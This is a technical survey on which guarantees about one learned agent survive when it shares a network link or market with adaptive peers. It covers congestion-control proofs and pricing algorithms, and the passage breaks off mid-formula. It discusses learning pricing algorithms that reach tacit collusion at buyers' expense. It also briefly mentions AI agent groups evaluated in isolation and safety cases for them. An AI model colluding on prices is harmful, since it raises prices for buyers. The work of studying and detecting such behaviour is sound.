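# Certifying one learned agent when it shares a resource with other adaptive agents

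## What a guarantee about one agent says when the resource is shared

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Its developers can test it, sometimes prove things about it, and then certify that it behaves well. After deployment, the agent may share a resource, such as the capacity of a network link or the customers of a market, with programs that other people built and that react to what it does. Network engineers and economists have long asked how much of the certificate still holds in that setting. The engineers work on congestion control, the rules that set how fast computers send data over the Internet, and the economists study what happens when competing sellers let algorithms set their prices. People who run groups of language-model agents have begun asking the same question more recently.

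Congestion control is a clear example. Linux, Windows and Apple systems use the CUBIC algorithm by default. Google uses a newer one, BBR, for its own services, and BBR has also spread well beyond Google. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, ran pairs of senders over an emulated link of 100 megabits per second. Two senders running version 3 of BBR shared the link well when its buffer (the memory where packets wait when they arrive faster than the link can carry them) was small or moderate. When one of the two ran CUBIC instead, BBR took most of the capacity at those buffer sizes, and with a round trip of a tenth of a second it left CUBIC very little, whichever sender started first. With a large buffer, two BBR senders shared the link badly, but BBR and CUBIC split it evenly at that same delay. Someone who had tested BBR only against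 itself would have wrongly expected it to share well with CUBIC when the buffer was small or moderate, and badly when it was large.

People wrote BBR's rule by hand, but the same thing can happen with a learned sender. Astraea's training explicitly rewarded fairness, and it shared well with copies of itself under the conditions it had met in training. But when it competed with a group of CUBIC senders on a link with a very small buffer, it got at least ten times the throughput of the average CUBIC sender.

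### A property, some environments, some peers

A *per-agent guarantee* is a claim, proved or tested, about how one agent behaves, such as "BBR shares a link fairly". To be complete, the claim must specify a property *P*, a set of environments *E* and a set of peers *Q*. A *peer* is another agent that uses the same resource and whose behaviour the certifier does not control. The guarantee is that *P* holds for every environment in *E* and every choice of peers from *Q*. Enlarging either set makes the claim stronger and harder to establish. The guarantee does not cover environments or peers outside these sets, so BBR's behaviour alongside CUBIC does not refute the good result for BBR alongside BBR.

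For a learned agent, the natural starting point for *E* is the *training range*, the span of conditions it met in training. Astraea's range covered round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds and links of 40 to 100 megabits per second. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, asks for evaluation over a representative range of bandwidths, delays and queue depths. Duke and Fairhurst add in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* that what counts as representative will change over time, so even a well-chosen *E* will become outdated.

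The peers get less attention than the environments, and they come in four forms.

The weakest guarantee covers an agent running alone. Mazilu and colleagues point out that the published evaluations of several learned senders put a single flow on a single path, which shows how well a sender fills an empty link but not how it affects other flows. In pricing, the counterpart is a theoretical result about Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff of each action in each situation. Under known conditions, Q-learning converges to the best policy for one agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that no general theorem of that kind covers several Q-learners in one market. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long-running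 groups of AI agents, similarly objects that safety evaluators examine a model in isolation and use the result to license its deployment, though it may behave differently among models from several vendors.

The next kind of guarantee covers an agent that shares the resource *with copies of itself*. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues), the standard that defines CUBIC, gives a good example. It states that competing CUBIC flows converge to equal throughput if they have the same round-trip time and cross the same bottleneck. This statement has all three parts, and the third is "other CUBIC flows". A theorem for another sender, PCC Vivace, covers any number of senders on one link, provided they all use Vivace's own objective.

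A guarantee can also hold *with a fixed list of peers*. Duke and Fairhurst set separate criteria for a congestion control algorithm that shares a network only with flows using the same algorithm and for one in mixed traffic. For mixed traffic, they require evaluation against the congestion control algorithms that the IETF has standardised. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) contains a template for arguing that a group of AI agents is safe, which ties the argument to the exact model snapshots tested. The list can also describe the peers instead of naming them. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove a result about prices that requires every seller in the market to use a learning algorithm from a class they define.

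A list of peers is hard to test fully, because testing an agent beside each peer separately does not cover combinations of peers, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the list gets longer. If each of four sellers runs one of four language models, 35 different markets are possible. Lee (2026) ran 11 of them in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. With ten models, 715 markets are possible.

The strongest form of guarantee covers the agent *with any peer*, and some guarantees of this kind are easy to get. The IETF wants every sender to have some form of "full backoff" or a pause. If heavy congestion persists, the sender drops to one packet per round trip and then waits longer and longer between packets. An engineer can check this from the sender's code, and it holds whoever else is on the link because it constrains only what the sender does when its packets go missing. In pricing, algorithms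 with vanishing regret offer a comparable guarantee. In the long run, they earn about as much per round as the best single fixed price would have earned in hindsight. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, note that at least one standard method achieves this even when an adversary picks the payoffs. Both guarantees cover only the agent's own conduct or earnings, not how much bandwidth its neighbours get or what buyers pay, which are usually the things a certifier would like to know.

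A guarantee that holds with any peer implies the other three, if an empty link counts as a limiting case. None of those three implies another. An agent can behave well with copies of itself but badly beside CUBIC, and the large-buffer case above shows that the reverse can also happen.

### Peers that change

An agent is *adaptive* if it changes its behaviour in response to others. It can change within a run, through further learning, or when its owner replaces it with a new version. Any of these changes can make an old test result out of date.

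A sender whose rule never changes can still react to its neighbours within a run. A CUBIC sender, for example, cuts its rate when it loses a packet, no matter whose traffic filled the buffer. A tester therefore cannot test a new agent against recorded CUBIC traffic, because the recording will not slow down as a live sender would. A live test avoids that problem, but it captures CUBIC's response only to the version of the agent tested. If the developer later retunes the agent to send faster, CUBIC will respond differently even if nobody changes CUBIC.

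Further learning changes a seller's pricing rule. What a seller earns from a price depends on what its rivals charge, so its learning problem keeps changing while they experiment or learn. Calvano and colleagues treat a pair of Q-learning sellers as settled only when neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Measurements taken at that point describe the pair's behavior then, and nothing guarantees the same behavior if one seller starts learning again or meets a different rival.

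Replacement is the crudest of these changes and, for deployed software, perhaps the most common. BBR entered the Linux kernel in 2016. Its first version caused sustained packet loss when several BBR flows shared a link with too small a buffer, and later versions fixed this. The draft specification of March 2026 describes version 3. Even a careful test against the first version now covers a peer that many networks no longer carry. Duke and Fairhurst observe that CUBIC and BBR both came into wide use without needing the IETF's approval first. The safety-case template in *Institutional Red-Teaming* lists model updates and prompt changes among its "defeaters", or events that undercut the safety argument.

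Replacing an agent can also be a slow reaction to another agent. If one company's new sender takes bandwidth from other companies' senders, those companies have a reason to ship more aggressive ones. IETF guidance has long warned against such an arms race. No single run can show it, because every algorithm stays the same throughout the run.

### The link

A *flow* is a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver. It usually crosses several links, and the one that limits its speed is the *bottleneck*. When packets arrive faster than the bottleneck can send them, the excess waits in its buffer. When the buffer is full, a simple router drops any new packets.

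The *round-trip time* is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The base round-trip time is its value on an empty network. Link speed multiplied by base round-trip time gives the *bandwidth-delay product*, the amount of data that fills the path without forming a queue. For a link of 100 megabits per second and a base round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, this is 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes), or about 833 packets of 1,500 bytes. The link is partly idle when less data than this is in flight, and any excess waits in the buffer.

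Engineers state buffer sizes in the same unit. A full buffer of *k* bandwidth-delay products adds *k* base round-trip times of waiting, so in the example a buffer of 0.2 adds at most 20 milliseconds and a buffer of 4 adds up to 400. The delay affects every flow that passes through the buffer.

CUBIC reacts to loss. It maintains a congestion window, the amount of data that a sender may have in flight without acknowledgement. When the network drops a packet, the sender multiplies the window by 0.7, stores the earlier size as $W_{max}$, and then lets the window grow again along the curve

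$$W(t) = C(t-K)^3 + W_{max}$$

where *t* is the time in seconds since the cut, *C* is a constant that the standard sets at 0.4, and *K* is the time the curve needs to climb back to $W_{max}$. From a window of 833 packets the sender falls to 583, and *K* is the cube root of 250/0.4, roughly 8.5 seconds. Growth is fast at first, almost flat around the old size, then fast again as the sender looks for new capacity. Since loss is the main thing that stops this growth, CUBIC tends to fill whatever buffer it finds.

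According to Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026), in *BBR Congestion Control*, BBR estimates how much data the path can hold by multiplying the highest delivery rate it has recently measured by the lowest round-trip time of the last ten seconds. It uses these estimates to control both its sending rate and the amount of data in flight. Version 3 slows down after losses, but its designers want full throughput even when the network drops up to 1 per cent of packets on average. At that loss rate and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Cardwell and colleagues put CUBIC's maximum at 3 megabits per second, however fast the link is. This probably explains much of the opening case, because losses are frequent in a small buffer and BBR backs off a good deal less after a loss than CUBIC, which cuts its window by 30 per cent.

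Even BBR's measurement of delay depends on which algorithms the other flows use. Cardwell and colleagues describe the lowest recent round-trip time as an attempt to estimate the path's true delay "when all connections sharing a bottleneck are using BBR". If a CUBIC flow keeps the buffer occupied, the lowest round-trip time also includes delay from that flow's queue.

### The market

The standard model of price competition carries the name of the economist Joseph Bertrand. In each round the sellers set their prices simultaneously, and buyers then divide among them or buy nothing. Most of the work on pricing algorithms uses the version that Calvano and colleagues adopted, in which seller *i*'s share of demand is

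$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and its profit is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$. Here *a* is the quality of the product, $a_0$ the appeal of not buying, *c* the cost of one unit, and *μ* measures how different the products seem to buyers. The usual values are *a* = 2, $a_0$ = 0, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.25.

The *competitive price* is the price at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where no seller gains by changing its price alone. It is somewhat above cost because the products are differentiated. The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' joint profit. For two sellers with the usual values, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives a competitive price of 1.4729 and a monopoly price of 1.9250. Each seller earns about 0.223 per round at the competitive price and about 0.337 at the monopoly price.

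In a single round, the monopoly price of 1.925 is unstable because either seller gains by undercutting it. If one seller charges 1.925 and the other cuts to 1.66, its most profitable reply, the second seller's profit rises from 0.337 to 0.412 and the first seller's falls to 0.200. When the rounds repeat, the first seller can respond with its own cuts, and the prospect of losing future profit may keep both prices up. Game theorists have shown that if the players are patient enough, any of a wide range of prices above the competitive one can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Researchers still use the single-round equilibrium as their baseline.

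Any price above that baseline is *supra-competitive*, whatever the cause. Two badly tuned algorithms, for example, can arrive at high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues want to reserve the word "collusion" for cases where a scheme of reward and punishment keeps prices high. Economists call the collusion tacit when sellers sustain such a scheme without any agreement.

The usual measure is the *collusion index*

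$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

in which $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Each earns about 0.304, so the index is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or 0.71. But 1.70 is only halfway between the two benchmark prices. Profit flattens out near the monopoly price, so an index of 0.7 does not mean that prices have gone 70 per cent of the way, and a reader has to check whether a study measured profit or price. The index can also turn negative for two opposite reasons, as Lee points out: prices may have dropped below the competitive level, or they may have gone so far above the monopoly level that buyers leave.

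### Who bears the cost

A link and a market are both commons in that one agent's gain can harm others who did not choose it. On a link, those others are mostly other senders and their users. A sender that sends more aggressively can reduce their share of the capacity, but it can also harm them without reducing their share. For example, a video call needs little bandwidth, but if a neighbour's download keeps a deep buffer full, every packet of the call waits in the same queue. Duke and Fairhurst therefore want evaluators assessing harm to consider added delay and packet loss as well as unequal capacity. One measure of harm is the fraction of its solo performance that a flow loses when it shares the link with a competitor.

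In the market, a seller that undercuts its rival harms the rival but benefits buyers, and nobody would ask a regulator to prevent that. When both sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.925, they both do well at the buyers' expense. In the two-seller model, the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from about 6 per cent at the competitive price to 27 per cent at the monopoly price, and those who still buy pay nearly a third more.

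The agents' owners would notice a failure on a shared network link and complain, but a failure in a shared market would show up in their accounts as good results. The property that a guarantee certifies therefore has to depend on the resource. Engineers mostly ask a well-behaved sender to give way to its neighbours, but a certifier may need to rule out the same restraint between competing sellers.

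## What can be proved about one sender on a shared link

A certifier who wants a sender to give way to other flows might start by requiring it to take its fair share of the link and no more. The sender would then have to work out its share without knowing the link's capacity or how many other flows are using it. It knows only when it sent each packet and when the acknowledgement came back, if one did.

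*Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show that this is not enough. Suppose a sender shares a link with three others, so its fair share is a quarter. If a single flow replaces the three and reproduces their combined traffic packet for packet, the first sender's packets meet the same queues and losses, so all its observations are the same. But its fair share is now a half. On a link of 100 megabits per second, its fair share is 25 megabits per second in the first case and 50 in the second, but any rule that turns observations into a sending rate gives the same rate in both.

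The sender could send at 25 either way, but it would then give up half its share whenever it met the single flow. Since one flow can imitate a hundred as easily as three, a sender that wanted to be safe in every case would have to send almost nothing. More training does not help, because the data does not show how many flows the sender is facing. So nobody can certify, from the sender alone, that it gets its fair share with any peer, and a fairness guarantee has to assume something about the other senders.

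### A rule that all senders follow

The usual assumption is that everyone on the link follows the same rule. Reno, the older standard algorithm that CUBIC was designed to improve on, is the classic case. Over time a Reno sender's average rate settles in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of packets the network drops. The formula appears nowhere in Reno's instructions. It emerges from the way the sender raises its window steadily and halves it after a loss.

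If both flows must run Reno, one flow cannot keep imitating three. The two flows see the same loss rate, so the formula gives them the same target rate. When one is sending three times as fast as the other, at least one is off its target and will change its rate. The rates stop changing only when they are equal. The rule excludes the confusing case without giving the first sender any new information about who else is on the link.

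Agarwal and colleagues call such a rule a *contract*, a function *r* = *f*(*s*) that links a sender's long-run average rate *r* to a signal *s* computed from its observations, such as the loss rate or the queueing delay. The function must be strictly decreasing, because a sender that sped up as congestion grew would cause still more congestion. The definition describes the steady state of an algorithm competing with itself.

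Counting equations shows why a contract produces equal shares. Take *n* flows on one link of capacity *C*. Flow *i* has a window $w_i$ and a base round-trip time $R_i$, and all the flows wait in the same queue for a time *d*, so flow *i* sends at the rate $w_i/(R_i + d)$. The unknowns are the *n* windows and *d*, which makes *n* + 1. A full link supplies only one equation, that the rates add up to *C*, and an endless number of splits satisfy it. A contract based on delay supplies the missing *n* equations:

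$$\frac{w_i}{R_i + d} = f(d) \quad \text{for every } i$$

The value of *d* is the same for every flow, so every flow has the same rate, *f*(*d*). The rates sum to *C*, so *n f*(*d*) = *C* and each flow gets *C*/*n*. Because *f* is strictly decreasing, only one value of *d* solves this equation.

The authors believe that any fair scheme of this kind amounts to a contract, but they have not proved it. The thought experiment does not depend on that belief.

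### What the choice of contract decides

The contract also fixes four other properties of the steady state: how far the rate goes wrong when the signal is noisy, how fair the outcome is between a flow that crosses several congested links and flows that cross only one, how fast congestion grows as more flows arrive, and how wide a range of link speeds the algorithm can handle. The table gives these properties for Reno, for Vegas (a delay-based algorithm from the 1990s) and for Swift (which Google built for its data centres), calculated with the formulas that Agarwal and colleagues derive.

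| | Reno | Vegas | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is proportional to | 1/√(loss rate) | 1/delay | 1/delay² |
| Error in the rate when noise doubles the signal | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Advantage of a flow crossing one congested link over a flow crossing two | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Growth in the signal when four flows replace one | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Range of rates if the signal can vary 200-fold | 14-fold | 200-fold | 40,000-fold |

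A steep rule like Swift's does well in the last two rows and badly in the two above them, and a gradual rule like Reno's does the opposite. This trade-off has been proved unavoidable for signals that add up along a path, as delay does. A designer building for a data centre with very fast links therefore has good reason to choose a different contract from one building for home connections, so mixed populations can arise without anyone making a mistake.

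Some designs do contain mistakes. TIMELY, another data-centre algorithm, responds to how fast the delay is changing. Once the delay is steady, its rate of change is zero for every flow, however unequal their sending rates, so it doesn't supply the missing equations. An earlier analysis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that TIMELY has infinitely many steady states, with no limit on how unequal the rates could be.

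Astraea, the learned sender trained with a reward for fairness, does have a contract, but a bad one. The authors recovered it by querying the neural network for the delay at which it would neither raise nor lower its window, at each of several link speeds. The points lie close to a straight line,

$$r = C_0\left(1 - \frac{d}{S_0}\right)$$

which reaches zero at the delay $S_0$. To see the trouble, take $C_0$ = 100 megabits per second and $S_0$ = 40 milliseconds (values chosen for illustration). Let one long flow cross two links of 37.5 megabits per second, each of which also carries a short flow. The short flows settle at a delay of 25 milliseconds and fill their links. The long flow sees both delays, 50 milliseconds in all, which is past the point where its rate reaches zero. It gets nothing, although all three flows run the same program. Slow links are a problem too, because all the low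 rates correspond to delays just below $S_0$, where a little timing noise makes a large difference; in an emulator, ordinary background noise was enough to starve some Astraea flows.

Deriving the contract from the network in this way helps a certifier because it exposes a fault that went unnoticed in training. But the analysis covers only Astraea senders sharing a link with other Astraea senders.

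### Two fair senders on one link

Nothing in the equation count survives if the senders follow different contracts. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Sender A sends at 100/*d* and sender B at 1000/*d*², with rates in megabits per second and *d*, the delay they share, in milliseconds. These are the shapes of the Vegas and Swift contracts. Any number of copies of A share a link equally at any capacity, and so do any number of copies of B. Put one of each on a link, and the delay settles where the two rates add up to the capacity:

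| Capacity | Shared delay | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 300 | 2 | 50 | 250 |

Which of the two senders is more aggressive depends on the link, because B's rate is always 10/*d* times A's, where *d* is the delay. As links get faster, the delay shrinks and B's advantage grows without limit. On a slow enough link, A gets more than B. At a capacity of 7.5, for example, the delay is 20, and A gets 5 while B gets 2.5.

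Retuning the constants does not help much. The curves *a*/*d* and *b*/*d*² cross at exactly one delay, *b*/*a*, so the two senders can have equal rates at only one level of congestion. An engineer who happened to test one A against one B at a capacity of 20 would see an equal split, but with two of each on the same link, every A would get about 6.2 and every B about 3.8.

Agarwal and colleagues do not analyse such mixtures, and they write that their definition does not let them reason about fairness between different algorithms. They also point out that different contracts can sometimes coexist. For example, some routers drop packets at random, and more often as the queue grows. This ties the loss rate to the delay, so a sender that responds to loss and one that responds to delay may reach similar sending rates. The delay-based algorithm Copa instead imitates Reno when it detects Reno-like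 competitors.

The example is too simple in one way, because A and B respond to the same signal. When the authors fitted contracts to measured traffic, CUBIC's rate followed the loss rate and BBR's followed the delay. On a link with a simple queue, buffer size largely determines how much delay builds up before packets are lost. This may partly explain why the split between BBR and CUBIC in the tests by Mazilu and colleagues changed so much with buffer size.

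### A proof for a sender alone

Some of the strongest proofs in congestion control involve no other senders. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) describes CCAC, a tool that either proves a property of an algorithm or finds a counterexample. The user writes the algorithm as logical formulas and asks whether something that should not happen can occur, such as the window falling below 90 per cent of the bandwidth-delay product within eight round trips.

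CCAC models the path as a queue that drains at a fixed average rate but can also delay packets by any amount up to a limit *D*, in any pattern. An automated solver searches for a delay pattern under which the property being checked fails. If there is none, the property holds for every path behaviour that the model allows. The model assigns no probabilities, because nobody knows the distribution of delays across the Internet and averages would hide the worst paths.

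The CCAC tool showed that Copa can lose up to half the link's capacity when a single element on the path adds jitter. With several such elements in a row, Copa's throughput can fall almost to zero. Two of CCAC's authors had designed Copa and had not foreseen this. For BBR, the tool found a path behaviour that stops it from detecting free capacity. CCAC's authors proposed a fix, which Facebook adopted in its own version of BBR.

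Under the earlier definition, the set of environments *E* is very large, but the set of peers *Q* is empty. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that two flows on one link lead to non-linear constraints, which their solver could not handle. They also analysed Copa with its detection of competitors switched off, which removes the part of the algorithm designed to deal with peers. *E* is limited too, because each solver run covers a short, fixed period, and a person has to set up a proof by induction to extend the result beyond it.

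The basic model cannot treat peers as part of the path, because its average capacity is constant and a rival that takes half the link for a minute is not a delay of at most *D*. A richer model could let the capacity vary, but a proof that bounds what the sender gets would still not bound how much it leaves for the rival. *Towards provably performant congestion control*, by Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, presents a later framework for designing algorithms with proofs. It lists cellular links, traffic limiters and operating-system jitter among the conditions the framework should withstand, and these are also features of the path.

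### Proofs for copies

PCC Vivace is a sender that learns while it runs. It tries a rate slightly above its current one and a rate slightly below, scores both, and moves towards the better score. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, define the score of sender *i* as

$$u_i = x_i^{t} - b\,x_i\,\frac{d(RTT_i)}{dT} - c\,x_i L_i$$

where $x_i$ is the sending rate, $L_i$ the loss rate, and the middle term penalises a growing round-trip time. The constants in their implementation are *t* = 0.9, *b* = 900 and *c* = 11.35. Because *t* is below 1, extra speed is worth more to a slow sender than to a fast one, while the penalties are at least as heavy for the fast one. Two senders with the same constants cannot both be at their best rates unless those rates are equal.

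Their first theorem is that if *n* Vivace senders share one bottleneck with a first-come, first-served queue, and all of them use this score, the senders' rates converge to a single configuration in which everyone sends equally fast. The theorem holds for any number of senders and any link capacity, but only when a sender's peers are copies of it.

It also concerns an idealised Vivace whose steps shrink towards zero. The actual program starts with small steps and enlarges them when it keeps moving in the same direction, because the idealised version would react too slowly to a changing network. This difference may matter, because Agarwal and colleagues measured unequal rates between Vivace flows when they tested a range of link speeds.

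Even when all the senders are copies of one another, a trait that helps one sender can harm the group. Wireless links lose packets for reasons unrelated to congestion, so a designer may want a sender to ignore random losses of up to, say, 5 per cent. A test of one sender on a lossy link would show only the benefit of this tolerance. Dong and colleagues prove that many such senders sharing a link will themselves cause losses of nearly that size. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the delay penalty and lets *t* approach 1, up to 20 such senders cause no loss, but 100 lose 4 per cent of their packets and 1,000 lose 4.9 per cent.

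Another of their theorems covers senders that are not exact copies of each other. It uses a simpler score in which each sender has its own penalty for loss, $c_i$. If the penalties are set to $c_i = C/x_i^*$, the senders converge to the chosen rates $x_i^*$. For example, a network operator can divide 100 megabits per second into 75 and 25 by setting the penalties to 4/3 and 4.

The result depends on the operator choosing both numbers. Suppose the owner of the slower sender also picks 4/3. If the link drops everyone's packets at the same rate, the same formula gives a sending rate of 58.3 for each sender. The link discards one packet in seven, so each gets 50 through. Both senders still run Vivace and still converge, but by giving loss less weight, the owner has doubled that sender's throughput and cut the other's by a third.

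The starvation theorem of Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022) covers algorithms that keep queueing delay within bounds and, on a steady link, settle into a narrow range of delays. Real paths also add delay variations unrelated to congestion. If those variations can exceed twice the width of that range, there are networks on which one of two flows starves even though both run the same algorithm. Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues (2024), in the slides for *Towards provably performant congestion control*, quote the result that existing methods for designing such algorithms "cannot always avoid starvation".

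Suppose two copies of sender A from the earlier example share a link, and one overestimates the delay by 1 millisecond. At a capacity of 20 megabits per second, their rates are 10.5 and 9.5, a negligible difference. At 200 they are 141 and 59, and at 2,000 they are 1,905 and 95. On fast links, the rule maps a wide range of rates to delays of a fraction of a millisecond, so a small error in the delay causes a large error in the rate.

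For every algorithm in the class the theorem covers, there is a network on which a sender can starve when it shares a link with a copy of itself. Since a copy is one possible peer, no algorithm in the class can be guaranteed to avoid starvation with *every* peer. Agarwal and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, in which the sender deliberately varies its rate so that the delay swings widely enough to stand out from the noise. They add that learned senders such as Astraea cannot produce such swings, because they respond deterministically to moving averages of past signals. If they are right, more training of the same kind of neural network will not fix the problem.

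### A proof for one named rival

Proofs exist for different algorithms sharing a link, but each pair of algorithms takes a lot of work. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, study the first version of BBR beside CUBIC. The two often fail to settle because of how BBR measures the empty path.

When BBR's lowest round-trip time has not changed for ten seconds, the sender cuts its rate almost to nothing for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can drain. CUBIC does not cut its rate at the same time, so if its window is large, some of the queue remains and BBR measures too high a round-trip time, by about 34 per cent in one run. BBR then uses a larger window for the next ten seconds, fills the buffer, and causes losses that shrink CUBIC's window. This makes the next measurement accurate, so BBR reduces its window, and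 CUBIC's window grows until it inflates a later measurement.

Earlier models of this pair assumed a steady state and predicted the split less well. A contract also describes a steady state, so it would miss the oscillation too. Scherrer and colleagues instead write equations for how the two algorithms change over time. They use these to prove that oscillation occurs under certain network conditions and to bound how uneven the split becomes. The result covers many networks with one bottleneck and different numbers of flows of each type. The guarantee holds for a fixed list of peer algorithms, which here contains only one.

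How evenly the flows share the link also depends on the mix. In their experiments with ten flows, five of each kind shared the link fairly evenly, while a minority of BBR flows took far more than its share. They warn that the balanced case does not generalise. They also had to examine versions 2 and 3 of BBR separately, and found that the changes reduce the oscillation but still have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness. To analyse a learned sender this way, someone would first have to find equations that describe it, and repeat that work after each retraining.

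### Guarantees that hold whoever is on the link

Dong and colleagues also prove that an idealised Vivace sender has vanishing regret on its own score, whatever its peers do. Some pricing algorithms have the same guarantee for their earnings.

The paper notes that the comparison with the best fixed rate takes the history of network conditions as given. This is a serious restriction when the peers are adaptive, because if the sender had held a higher rate throughout, a CUBIC neighbour would have backed off and the history would have been different.

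The authors argue informally that CUBIC should not overwhelm Vivace. When CUBIC keeps the buffer full, the delay hardly changes, so Vivace's delay penalty vanishes and it competes on loss alone. This argument gives no limit on the harm Vivace can do to CUBIC, and the authors suspect that no loss-based sender can combine consistently high performance with fairness to older traffic.

Certificates for neural networks cover any peer by a different method. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) train a learned sender and formally check it at each training step. The system was later renamed Canopy. They start from Orca, in which a neural network periodically multiplies CUBIC's window by a factor between a quarter and four. Adding random noise of at most 5 per cent to Orca's delay readings was enough to make it leave much of a link unused.

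A property in the system has the form "for every sequence of recent observations in the set *X*, the next action lies in the set *Y*". For example, if queueing delay has stayed above some multiple of the round-trip time, the sender does not increase its window. The verifier checks a property by feeding the network a whole range of inputs at once and computing a range that is sure to contain every possible output. If that range lies inside *Y*, the property holds for all the inputs and the system issues a certificate. If part of it lies outside, the distance becomes a penalty in training, which steers the network towards behaviour that the verifier can certify.

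The definition does not mention peers, which can influence the sender only through what it observes. The certificate covers all observations in *X*, whatever caused them, so it holds with any peer, adaptive or not. But it certifies only the sender's next action. For example, a sender certified for the delay property might share a link with a CUBIC flow that keeps a deep buffer full. The property's condition would then be true nearly all the time, so the sender would not be allowed to raise its window while CUBIC kept raising its own. The certified sender could end up with very little of the link's capacity, and its certificate would still be correct.

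In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee about the queue rather than the sender. A controller, which may be a neural network or an agent based on a language model, proposes how to serve the queues at a link. A separate component, the certified operator, replaces the proposal with the closest action that satisfies a list of constraints. The central constraint keeps each queue below a cap. Suppose the cap is 100 packets, a queue holds 70, and at most 50 more can arrive in the next interval. At least 20 then have to leave, so if the controller proposes removing 10, the operator raises that to 20. If the link cannot remove that many, the operator reports that the constraints are infeasible, gets as close to meeting them as it can, and logs the shortfall.

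Their safety theorem holds for any controller, even a hostile one, and for senders that run any algorithm and adapt in any way, as long as the senders' combined traffic stays under a declared limit. If traffic exceeds the limit, the operator records a breach and the guarantee lapses for that interval. The theorem also requires a valid upper bound on the current queue and a link that delivers a known minimum of the service ordered. The authors have tested the design only in simulation.

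A further theorem extends the result to a network of queues. Each queue passes on an upper limit for the traffic it will send, and the next queue uses that limit in its own check. Designers need not reveal how their controllers work, but *every* queue must run a certified operator, and traffic can flow in loops only if an extra condition keeps the limits from growing as they go round. The guarantee therefore covers almost any other sender, but only queues of a specified class.

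The theorem guarantees only a limit on the length of the queue. The constraint counts discarded packets as removed, just like forwarded ones, so an operator can meet the cap by discarding a sender's traffic. The framework also lets the operator add a minimum service rate for a protected class of traffic, which would give that class a share of the link's capacity whatever the other senders did. A sender cannot impose such a minimum on its neighbours.

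## What can be proved about one seller's pricing algorithm

A seller knows what it charged and how much it sold, but the competitive price also depends on its rivals' costs, which it usually does not know. A rule that every seller must charge the competitive price would therefore be as hard to follow as a rule that every sender must take its fair share.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, instead propose a standard that a seller can meet by itself. They count a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the best reply to the market it faces, whatever its rivals do. The reasoning is that a colluding seller gives up profit in every round. In the two-seller market described earlier, when both sellers charge the monopoly price, each forgoes 0.075 per round by not undercutting the other. A regulator who can measure that gap does not need to know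 what the seller intended.

### Regret and calibrated regret

Suppose a seller with a cost of *c* per unit has posted the prices $p_1, \dots, p_T$ over *T* rounds. Let $x_t(p)$ be the quantity it would have sold in round *t* at price *p*, given what its rivals charged in that round. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single fixed price in hindsight:

$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(p-c)\,x_t(p) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

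*Calibrated regret*, also known as swap regret, allows a finer comparison. It uses a table *σ* that gives a substitute for each price, such as "0.60 wherever the seller charged 0.66, and no change elsewhere":

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

A table with the same substitute for every price amounts to a single fixed price, so calibrated regret is never smaller than plain regret.

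A seller with private information can have low plain regret while charging most buyers a collusive price. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, sellers A and B have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. Seller A can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.5. It offers them a price of 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, while B charges all buyers 0.66. A earns 0.178 per round. Its best fixed price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so its plain regret is slightly below zero even though three buyers in four face a collusive price. A's profit from the low-value buyers offsets what it loses by overcharging the others. Calibrated regret detects this loss because it tests replacements for each price separately. Charging 0.60 instead of 0.66, while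 still offering 0.30 to the low-value buyers, would have raised A's profit to 0.191.

Some algorithms drive regret towards zero whatever the rivals do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a standard one called exponential weights. It keeps a running total of what each price would have earned and picks prices at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially in those totals. With *k* prices and profits between 0 and *h*, its expected regret after *n* rounds is at most

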